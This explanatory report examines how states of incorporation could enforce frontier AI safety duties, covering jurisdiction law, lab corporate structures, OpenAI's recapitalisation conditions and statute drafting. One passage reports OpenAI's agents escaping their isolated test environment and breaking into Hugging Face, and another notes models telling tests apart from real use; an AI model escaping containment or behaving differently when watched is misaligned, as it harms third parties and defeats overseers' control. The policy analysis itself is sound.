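# Incorporation-based jurisdiction as a way to enforce frontier AI safety rules worldwide

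## What home-state jurisdiction is and why it matters for AI safety

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and conduct. States mostly make and enforce rules for what happens on their own territory. They also have some authority over their nationals who act abroad, and companies have a nationality much as people do. Home-state jurisdiction is the power a state has over a company because the company is incorporated or headquartered there, or has its controlling owners there.

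Home-state jurisdiction matters for AI safety because the industry is concentrated. Few companies train models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and most of the leading ones (the "frontier labs") are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sell in most countries and run offices in several. A French safety statute would cover what these labs do or sell in France, while an American statute could cover their conduct everywhere, because they remain American companies wherever they operate. One legislature could therefore bind most of the leading labs without a treaty, though Chinese labs would remain largely outside its reach.

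There is little binding law to extend so far. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but find that most risk management remains voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into legal requirements. A company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Laws are harder to escape, but a company may be able to avoid one through regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging its business so that a weaker set of rules applies. For a lab, the obvious form is reincorporation, which means changing its legal place of formation, with or without moving staff, offices or computers.

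### Making a rule, trying a case, compelling obedience

Lawyers split jurisdiction into three powers because different rules govern each. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions of them from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a widely consulted summary of American foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law to someone, chiefly through courts or administrative tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority of a state "to exercise its power to compel compliance with law".

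A state that had no right to make a rule has no right to try or punish anyone under it. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works to codify international law, makes this point in a 2006 survey of extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning authority over matters outside a state's territory. Even when a state may validly make a rule for conduct abroad and its courts may validly hear the case, its officials have no right to search an office or make an arrest in another country without that country's consent.

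A court can apply its country's law to a foreign company and still be unable to enforce its ruling. In 2000 a Paris court applied French law to Yahoo!, an American internet company, and ordered it to block access by users in France to Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. Yahoo! went to a federal court in California, which declared in 2001 that the order was unenforceable in the United States. An appeals court later had the suit dismissed on procedural grounds. Either way, the French court could not send anyone to California to make the company obey. The International Law Commission cites this case and a German prosecution for online Holocaust denial as examples of national courts holding that their inability to enforce did not affect their jurisdiction.

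A home state can usually compel a company to act abroad without sending anyone there, because the company's directors, offices or bank accounts are within its borders. An order served on a head office in San Francisco can require the company to shut down a model running on servers in Dublin. The Irish government may object, and Irish law may forbid the act, but the compulsion takes place in California. If another country could make rules for the same lab but not enforce them, an identical rule could become what Cedric Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, calls a dead letter.

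### When international law lets a state make rules for conduct abroad

In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to extend their laws to acts abroad, except where a specific rule forbids it. The case was about whether Turkey could prosecute a French ship's officer for a fatal collision on the high seas. Ryngaert finds that in practice governments point to a recognised ground, usually one from a list that a Harvard research project drew up in 1935, rather than relying on that discretion. Four of those grounds are relevant to AI labs, and some fit a safety rule better than others.

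Territory is the most secure basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, including conduct that only starts or ends there. A training run in a Texas data centre falls under American law whoever owns the company. A state's claim to jurisdiction is less certain when the conduct has only a brief or incidental connection to its territory. American authorities have treated an email routed through an American server, or a dollar payment cleared through a New York bank, as enough to establish jurisdiction. Ryngaert thinks such claims are problematic because nobody could foresee which country's law would apply. The same objection would apply to a government that claimed jurisdiction over a foreign lab because some of the lab's traffic crossed a local cable.

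The nationality ground lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, and the International Law Commission counts corporations among them. This ground is largely uncontested. In criminal law, many states limit it to serious offences or to acts that are also crimes where they took place, but Ryngaert sees no sign that international law requires either limit. Several governments already use it to require locally incorporated firms to check for human rights and environmental harm in their foreign operations. Some scholars reject the ground altogether, arguing that what a national does abroad need not disturb order at home. That argument is weaker against a safety rule for frontier AI, because if a lab loses control of a model in one country, or a thief copies it there, the damage could spread to other countries, including the lab's home state.

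A state may also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct because of its effects at home. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the predecessor of the current summary, covers conduct abroad that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" within the territory. Competition authorities use this ground against foreign cartels, and American use of it caused disputes with European governments for decades. It is awkward for AI safety because a rule meant to prevent accidents applies when harm is possible but neither present nor intended. A government might argue that a serious risk is itself an effect, but the wording does not clearly cover that.

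Protection of the state is a narrower ground. It covers acts by foreigners abroad that threaten a state's fundamental interests, and counterfeiting and espionage are the standard examples. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the conduct must be "directed against" the security of the state or a few similar interests, which covers a spy who steals a model but not a careless lab. Two further grounds, injury to a state's nationals abroad and crimes of universal concern such as genocide, are even less useful as a basis for requiring software testing.

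The *Restatement (Fourth)* bases the whole list on a single requirement, a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it wants to regulate. Ryngaert regrets that the phrase is left undefined. The vagueness does little harm to a home state, since the *Restatement* names nationality as one such connection. It is a problem for a government with only a weak link to a lab, and it could be one for a state of incorporation too, if the company has little more than a registered address there.

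### How a company gets its nationality

The leading authority on the nationality of companies is *Barcelona Traction*, a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. The company, Barcelona Traction, was formed under Canadian law and supplied electricity in Spain, where a court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain, saying that Belgians held 88 per cent of the shares and that the Spanish authorities had in effect stripped them of their investment. The ICJ (1970) rejected the claim because the company was Canadian. It held that the traditional rule gives the right to protect a company to the state under whose laws it is incorporated and where it has its registered office, and that in general only that state may bring a claim for a wrong done to the company.

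The judges reasoned on practical grounds that shares in international companies are scattered and change hands often, so a rule based on ownership would let several governments press rival claims at once. It would also be hard to justify counting an owner of 90 per cent but not an owner of 1 per cent. Canada had stopped pursuing the matter in the 1950s, but this did not help Belgium, because Canada kept the right to pursue it and was free not to.

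Under this rule, foreign investors do not change an AI lab's nationality, however much of it they own, and American investors do not make a foreign lab American. Founders are free to choose where to incorporate, and the ICJ called the choice of Canada "an act of free choice". Incorporation alone may not be enough, though summaries of the case tend to make this sound more settled than it is. The ICJ said that no absolute test of "genuine connection" had won general acceptance for companies, but it then listed Barcelona Traction's ties to Canada. The company had been under Canadian law for more than fifty years, had kept its accounts and share registers in Canada, had held board meetings there for many years, and was listed in Canadian tax records. A lab that reincorporated last month in a country where it employs nobody would have none of these ties.

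The International Law Commission later wrote an exception for such cases. Under Article 9 of the *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (Centre for International Law, 2006), a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. It is treated as a national of another state only if that state's nationals control it, it has no substantial business where it is incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in that other state. A Californian lab that moved only its legal papers to a small island would probably still count as American under this test. If it also opened a real research office on the island, the exception would no longer apply and the island would become its state of nationality.

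*Barcelona Traction* and Article 9 both concern diplomatic protection, that is, which government may complain when another state wrongs a company. Neither decides which government may regulate the company. Extending them to regulation relies on an argument from reciprocity, which Ryngaert reports with some reserve, that nationals owe their state's laws respect abroad because they enjoy its protection there. The International Law Commission makes the same connection in a footnote that refers questions of corporate nationality to its work on other topics. Domestic legislatures can define the companies they cover by headquarters or control as well as by incorporation, but they then have to defend that wider definition to other governments.

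### Home states and host states

A host state has power over a company only because the company sells, operates or causes effects there. Whether a state is home or host depends on the company, so the United States is the home state of OpenAI and a host state to any foreign lab with American customers. A lab can also have more than one home state, as Google DeepMind does because it is run from London and has an American parent company.

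Host states can have considerable power over foreign companies. Ryngaert describes how the European Union uses access to its market as a territorial basis for regulating foreign companies, which then change what they do worldwide in order to sell in Europe. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when companies find it easiest to follow the European rule everywhere. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, give an example from copyright. If OpenAI trained a model on a pirate website operated in Ukraine, it would lose the right to sell that model in the EU under European rules. Losing that right is a large sanction, but the EU's power goes no further. A lab that gives up the European market, or has not yet entered it, has little to lose, whereas a home state can still fine the company, replace the terms on which it exists, or take its directors to court.

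### The safety duties at issue

A home state would want to impose a few duties on a frontier lab, some of which start to matter earlier than others.

- Publishing a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company looks for and what it will do on finding them. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the binding AI Act, asks companies to confirm theirs at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, according to Kyrychenko and colleagues, and to show it to the EU's AI Office unredacted within five business days.
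- Letting outsiders test the model. The same Code asks for free access for several independent evaluators, including access to the model's written reasoning. Testing before release has already changed decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which is a reason to give testers more time and deeper access.
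- Reporting incidents, such as a theft, a dangerous failure or a model that evades its controls, to a government that can act on the news.
- Securing model weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company.
- Obeying an order to stop training a model or to stop releasing it. Under the Code a company that finds a risk unacceptable should itself hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A government order would take that judgment out of the company's hands.

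Some safety measures are needed before a lab first sells a model. Weights need protection as soon as training produces something worth stealing, and an order to stop training is useless once training has finished. Incidents can happen, and testing can be necessary, while a model is running only inside the company, where its engineers may already be using it for research. At that stage, a government whose only link to the lab is its customers has no sales to block. It can threaten to close its market later, and a lab that plans to sell there will listen, but it cannot inspect the building or halt the computers. The home state can, and so can any state where the lab does the work, because the data centre or the staff are on its territory. For the leading American labs, these are very often the same government, which makes it easy to miss that its power rests on two separate links, incorporation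 and location.

A lab that moves may break one link to its home state and keep another. For any legal instrument that a home state might use to impose these duties, it therefore matters whether the instrument depends on where the lab is incorporated and whether it would still apply after the lab left. A duty on companies formed under American law lapses when the lab reincorporates abroad, unless the statute also names headquarters or control. A condition on running a large data centre in Texas applies wherever the lab is incorporated, for as long as it uses those computers.

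## Finding out which labs a government can reach

For each lab, a government needs to know where the parent company is incorporated, where the headquarters are, what the main subsidiaries are and who controls the group. It also needs to know where the staff, training computers and paying customers are. Public records show most of these links, but the records are scattered across several registers.

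The parent company is the easiest to look up. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, whose cover page gives its place of incorporation and head office. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives Delaware and San Francisco. Once a company is listed, its annual reports also give its significant subsidiaries, main properties and revenue by region. Private companies are harder to research. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed its own share-sale papers confidentially, so an outsider has to rely on state business registers, court papers and the nonprofit's tax returns. A lab's terms of service identify the subsidiary that contracts with customers in each region, and a local regulator can usually serve papers on that subsidiary.

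Company names can mislead. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group, was formerly called OpenAI, Inc., according to its tax return for 2024. When the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed documents from the group in August, the subpoena listed the old and new names as two entities. It did not name OpenAI Group PBC, the company that now runs the business, but a general clause covered all affiliates. Without such a clause, a safety order could bind a company that holds neither the model weights nor the computers.

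Control is harder to establish, because votes and shares often belong to different people. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27 per cent. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent but chooses the board through a special share class called Class N, as an opinion article in Fortune (2026) explains. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. After the share sale, a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally.

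The table applies the procedure to eight labs. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) are Chinese. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI lab, xAI, in February 2026. Companies reorganise often, and the entries for labs other than OpenAI and Anthropic describe early 2026.

| Lab | Parent and place of incorporation | Headquarters | Main subsidiaries | Who controls it | Staff, training computers, revenue |
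|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit) over OpenAI Group PBC, both Delaware | San Francisco | OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Global, OpenAI Holdings; an Irish company for Europe | The Foundation, through Class N stock | Staff mainly in San Francisco; rented computers, including a large site in Abilene, Texas; customers worldwide |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC, Delaware | San Francisco | Irish and British companies | Trust elects most directors; founders hold most general votes | Staff mainly in San Francisco; computers rented from Amazon and Google, including a large site in Indiana; customers worldwide |
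| Google DeepMind | Alphabet Inc., Delaware | London (lab); Mountain View, California (parent) | Google LLC (Delaware); DeepMind Technologies (UK) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Researchers mainly in London and California; Google's own data centres, mostly American; about half of revenue from the US |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc., Delaware | Menlo Park, California | Meta Platforms Ireland | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of votes | Staff mainly in the US; own data centres, including Ohio and Louisiana; most revenue from outside the US |
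| xAI | SpaceX, Texas (xAI was formed in Nevada) | Starbase, Texas (parent); Palo Alto, California (lab) | X Corp., the social network | Elon Musk | Researchers mainly in California; computers around Memphis, Tennessee |
| Mistral | Mistral AI, France | Paris | American and British companies | Its founders, with investors including the Dutch firm ASML | Staff mainly in France; rented computers and its own site near Paris; Europe is the largest market |
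| DeepSeek | Hangzhou DeepSeek, China | Hangzhou | A Beijing company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Staff and known computers in China; no published accounts |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Alibaba Group Holding, Cayman Islands | Hangzhou | Chinese operating companies; a cloud company in Singapore | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most directors | Staff and most revenue in China; data centres in China and abroad |

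Five of the eight labs have parent companies incorporated and headquartered in the United States, so Congress could reach them by either test. The federal government charters almost no ordinary companies, but its statutes commonly cover any company formed under the law of a US state. Congress as well as Delaware can therefore base jurisdiction on a Delaware charter. At the state level, Delaware charters the parents of four of these labs but hosts little of their work, while all five have their headquarters or most of their researchers in California.

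British authorities can inspect Google DeepMind's London offices and give orders to Alphabet's British subsidiary, but the subsidiary's nationality gives them no authority over a training run that Alphabet carries out in Iowa. Alibaba's place of incorporation is a poor guide to which governments can reach it. Its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, where courts could wind it up, but the islands have no engineers to question or data centre to inspect. China can regulate Alibaba without going through the parent, because the operating companies are Chinese and the work is done on Chinese territory. An American rule that defined Chinese labs by the parent's place of incorporation would cover DeepSeek but miss Alibaba's parent.

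### What a charter gives the state that grants it

A charter, or certificate of incorporation, creates an American company under one state's law. More than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are chartered in Delaware. They choose it for its long record of decided cases and for its Court of Chancery, where specialist judges hear business disputes without a jury. A Delaware company needs an agent in the state to receive legal papers, but it doesn't need an office there.

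Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the chartering state to relations among a company's directors, officers and shareholders. The US Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) that without this rule, several states could make conflicting demands on a company. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs how shareholders elect its directors and what those directors owe the company, even though its headquarters are in San Francisco. The doctrine does not cover how a company treats outsiders. Federal law and the laws of the states where Anthropic operates and sells determine whether it must test a model before releasing it, and some of those states now have AI safety statutes.

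Safety enters Delaware law indirectly, through the directors' duty to oversee the company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Two years later the Court of Chancery let a similar claim go ahead against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX. A lab's directors could face the same kind of suit if they had set up no way to hear about dangerous model behaviour.

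This is a weak tool for a government, though. Shareholders bring these suits, usually after the harm, and any damages go to the company. To win, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its corporate powers, but revocation ends the legal entity without making any model safer.

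Delaware also offers the public benefit corporation (PBC), a form that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The form protects directors who give up profit for safety but does little to make them do so. Directors owe no legal duty to the public, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. To sue, shareholders must together own at least 2 per cent of the stock or, in a listed company, stock worth at least $2 million if that is less.

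A Delaware public benefit corporation can also drop that status easily. Since 2020 it has needed only a simple majority of the voting shares to become an ordinary company. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a similar form, and dropped the status in 2024 without announcing it.

Anthropic has added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to this structure. The trust could in principle replace directors who neglected safety, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Delaware's courts would enforce whatever the documents provide on that point, but they would not decide whether the trustees were right about a model's risks. Delaware's attorney general has no standing role in the matter.

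### The conditions on OpenAI's recapitalisation

Two attorneys general had far more power over OpenAI, because the group has a charity at its head. OpenAI, Inc. began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money. In 2024 the company planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review that October and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, ran an investigation alongside hers.

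Jennings's leverage came from OpenAI's Delaware charter and charity law. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in this case meant all of humanity. Bonta could act because of OpenAI's presence in California. The recitals in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) rely on a state law under which the attorney general supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Both offices also benefited from a deadline, since SoftBank could cut a large investment if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025.

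OpenAI gave up its first plan and proposed a PBC that the nonprofit would control. In October 2025 both offices agreed not to object, on conditions that overlap heavily:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the PBC's own charter.
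- The Safety and Security Committee stays a committee of the nonprofit's board. It reviews how the group develops and deploys models, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but may observe its meetings. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve on the nonprofit's board alone.
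- OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.
- California must have 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a cut in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

Some of these terms are weaker than they first appear. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds its Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up. The promise to keep the headquarters in California is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. The notice period gives California time to go to court but no veto. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue. That definition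 determines when directors must set aside shareholders' returns.

California can enforce its memorandum as a contract. Both sides accepted the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement that she does not object, which draws its force from her continuing power over the nonprofit. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that both offices reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI failed to meet the conditions. The Foundation could also enforce the mission-only rule, since its stake is well above the 2 per cent that a PBC suit requires. However, the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors as also sitting on the PBC's board, so they would be suing over their own decisions.

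Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the bargain a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Later testimony counts partly against him. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter, the committee's chair, said that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. But this is Kolter's own account, and the public does not know which models he meant or why the committee wanted more time.

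The committee faced a harder case in the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment during cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's clearest power, to stop a release, did not help because the accident happened during testing. Its wider authority to review model development covered the tests, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had staff of its own. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as its second separate director.

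Bonta then served a subpoena on 30 September, and Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Delaware had served one too. On 16 November California sued the Foundation and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered the state's subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes the company's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

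The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. Both claims rest on general California law, which would apply equally to a French company that tested models in San Francisco. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the surrender of any resulting profits, and court orders to change the company's practices. The orders matter most, since the fines would be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted many violations. Alabama had used its own subpoena power in August, although OpenAI is neither incorporated nor headquartered there.

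The charter and the charity let the two offices shape who decides on safety inside OpenAI before anything went wrong. California's case after the accident rests on where OpenAI works and whom it may harm, and a state could bring a similar case against a lab with no charity above it. The earlier bargain would be hard to repeat because neither Anthropic nor any other lab in the table has a charity as its parent. No attorney general could have asked their boards for the same terms on the same basis.

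### Moving a charter from one US state to another

An American company can change the state where it is incorporated and keep its contracts, debts, staff and offices. The board adopts a resolution, shareholders with a majority of the votes approve it, and the company files papers in the old state and the new one. Delaware once required every shareholder to agree to a direct conversion, but since 2022 a majority has been enough. Companies had long reached the same result by merging into an empty company formed in the new state.

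SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, and Tesla followed in June, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's Tesla pay award. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025. Dropbox, Roblox and the advertising firm The Trade Desk reincorporated in Nevada, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reincorporated in Texas. Dropbox's chief executive, Drew Houston, held enough votes to approve its move alone.

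Zuckerberg's majority would probably let him do the same at Meta. Based on the figures in Anthropic's filing, its founders would also have the votes, unless its charter gives another class of stock a say. But they would first need a resolution from the board, and the trust elects a majority of its members.

Delaware's courts have not stopped companies from reincorporating in other states. When shareholders of the travel company Tripadvisor challenged its planned move to Nevada, the Delaware Supreme Court held in February 2025 that the decision deserved the ordinary deference courts give to directors, even though Nevada law might expose the directors and the controlling shareholder to fewer lawsuits. The next month Delaware's legislature gave controlling shareholders more protection, partly to keep companies from leaving. A state that competes for charters in this way is unlikely to attach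 expensive safety duties to them.

If a company moves its incorporation out of Delaware, the state's law on directors' duties does not govern its later conduct, though claims over earlier conduct generally survive. In Nevada, directors are personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing breach of the law, so a suit like the one over Blue Bell would be much harder to win. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the 3 per cent threshold, which would be $30 billion of stock in a company worth $1 trillion. A PBC that moves is also no longer covered by Delaware's PBC statute, and must either become a PBC under the new state's law or become an ordinary company.

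A lab that reincorporates in another US state keeps the duties that depend on its location. California's unfair competition law, its AI safety statute and its supervision of charitable assets would still cover a San Francisco lab that moved its charter to Nevada. Federal law would continue to treat the lab as American.

If OpenAI's public benefit corporation moved its charter to Nevada, only some of the conditions set by California and Delaware would survive. It might not owe California notice if it kept the same mission and Class N rights, because the state's 21-day notice list covers a move of headquarters but does not mention a change of chartering state. Delaware would probably get advance notice, because its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, required it for significant changes in corporate governance. California could still enforce its memorandum in San Francisco, but the rule that directors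 consider only the mission would need a new basis in Nevada law, because the memorandum ties that rule to a section of Delaware's corporate code.

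## Writing a safety rule that follows a company abroad

A lab may escape federal law by moving its work to another country, though not by moving its charter from Delaware to Nevada. American courts presume that federal laws apply only to conduct inside the United States, even when the defendant is an American company. International law would let Congress regulate what OpenAI does in Dublin, but a judge will not assume that Congress has chosen to.

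### The presumption that statutes apply only at home

Ali Boureslan, an American citizen, worked in Saudi Arabia for a company incorporated in Delaware. He sued under the Civil Rights Act, alleging that the company had harassed and dismissed him because of his race, religion and national origin. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect him, even though he and his employer were both American, because Congress had not clearly extended it to workplaces abroad. Congress amended the Act the same year to cover American citizens who work abroad for American employers or for foreign companies that those employers control.

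The Court applied the presumption to securities fraud in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). The Australian bank had bought HomeSide, a mortgage company in Florida. Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia alleged that HomeSide's managers had inflated the value of its assets. For decades, lower courts had asked whether enough of the conduct or its effects had occurred in the United States. The Supreme Court abandoned that test and limited the fraud provision to trades on American exchanges and other trades made in the United States, even though the alleged deception began in Florida. It also held that a general mention of foreign commerce in a statute's definitions does not overcome the presumption.

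Congress responded within weeks by restoring the older test for cases the government brings. But it put the new language in a provision about which cases courts may hear, whereas *Morrison* had treated geographic reach as a question about the fraud rule itself. Defendants argued for years that the amendment therefore had no effect, until a federal appeals court sided with the government in 2019. Drafters of a safety bill can avoid that dispute by stating the bill's geographic reach in the section that creates the duties.

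*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the method US courts now use to decide whether a statute applies abroad. A court first looks for a clear sign that the statute covers foreign conduct. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's "focus", roughly the conduct Congress set out to regulate, and checks whether that conduct took place in the United States. In this case, the European Community and 26 of its member states had sued the tobacco company under RICO, the American racketeering statute, over an alleged money-laundering scheme. The Court examined RICO provision by provision and held that its offences reach some foreign racketeering, because Congress had written several of the underlying crimes to apply abroad. But it also held that private claimants can recover only for injuries inside the United States, so the suit failed.

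Suppose a safety statute requires developers to test a model before using it but doesn't say whether it applies abroad. A lab in San Francisco then trains and uses a model through an Irish company on computers in Norway. The statute applies if judges decide that its focus is the decision to go ahead, which executives made in San Francisco, but not if they decide that its focus is the training or the use. Nobody would know the answer until a court ruled, and by then the model would have been running for months. A sentence in the statute stating its reach would settle the question. Because courts examine each provision separately, that sentence should cover the testing duty, the power to demand documents and the penalties.

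### Choosing what brings a company under the rule

A scope clause has to establish a link between the company and the country, and pick out the few companies whose work is dangerous enough to regulate. Training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) and research spending can be used only for the second task, because a lab in Hangzhou does not become connected to the United States by spending $10 billion on research.

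Incorporation is the easiest link to prove, since it appears in a public register, and the one other governments have the least ground to object to. It is also the easiest to drop, because a board resolution and a shareholder vote can end it. Headquarters are harder to move, because executives and their families have to go too. To locate a company's headquarters, Congress could borrow a test for a safety law from *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts could hear a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its officers direct and coordinate its activities, not an office where the board merely holds its meetings.

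Neither link covers a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate company under another country's law. To cover one, the clause has to mention control. A drafter can define control as holding more than half the votes or as having the practical power to direct the business. The voting test is easy to check, but companies can easily avoid it. The practical test is harder both to avoid and to prove.

A rule triggered by training a model in the country also covers foreign labs, and it applies before they have sold anything. But a lab can move its computing abroad without moving its engineers, and it could also do the main training run in one country and later training in another. A rule triggered by offering a model in the country, as the EU AI Act mostly is, covers foreign labs wherever they train, but it does little about models that a lab keeps for its own use.

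If a home state's rule depends on only one of these links, labs can avoid the rule by dropping that link. The state can instead cover companies that have any of the links and vary how far their duties reach. A company that is incorporated or run in the country could owe the duties for all its work worldwide, while a foreign company could owe them only for the models it trains or offers there.

Most frontier laws use training compute to identify dangerous companies. A lab knows the figure before it starts training and can document it. But compute becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve, because a later model can reach the same ability with less of it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than models, with a trigger such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development.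 Much of the risk comes from how a company works, including how well it protects its weights and how much access its engineers give to AI agents. Rules about models also lead to arguments over whether each update counts as a new model.

Regulating the company also helps when copies of a model sit on servers in several countries at once. To determine whose law governs the model, officials would need to know only who controls the company that holds it, not where the model is.

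A spending threshold meant for very large companies would miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply, for example by training it on a stronger model's answers. A corporate group could stay below the threshold by spreading its spending over several companies, unless the law counts their spending together. Officials would also need financial accounts that some foreign labs do not publish. A threshold can be too low as well. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the Trump adviser David Sacks objects that a draft bill from Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

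### How the outbound investment rule reaches subsidiaries

The United States already regulates what American companies do through foreign subsidiaries. The Treasury's outbound investment rule, for example, has applied since January 2025 to American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology.

The rule binds every "US person", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, entities organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A foreign subsidiary is usually not a US person, but the rule calls it a "controlled foreign entity" if a US person is its parent. A parent normally holds more than half of the subsidiary's voting shares or of the votes on its board. General partners and the investment advisers of pooled funds also count as parents.

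The Treasury requires the American parent to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent its foreign subsidiary from making any investment that the parent could not lawfully make itself. If the parent fails to do so, the Treasury can fine the parent, whose money is within its reach, without claiming authority over a company in Singapore or Ireland. A safety statute could likewise require American labs to take all reasonable steps to make their subsidiaries test models and report incidents. That standard would be a weak point, since a lab that took those steps and still failed to control its subsidiary would have broken no rule. For a duty as serious as protecting model weights, Congress might prefer to hold the parent responsible for the result.

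The rule also forbids investment in a Chinese company that is developing an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Above 10²³ operations, the investor must notify the Treasury. Systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use can trigger the rule at any size.

President Biden created the programme in 2023 by an executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president such powers only during a declared national emergency. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, as part of the annual defence bill. The act gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

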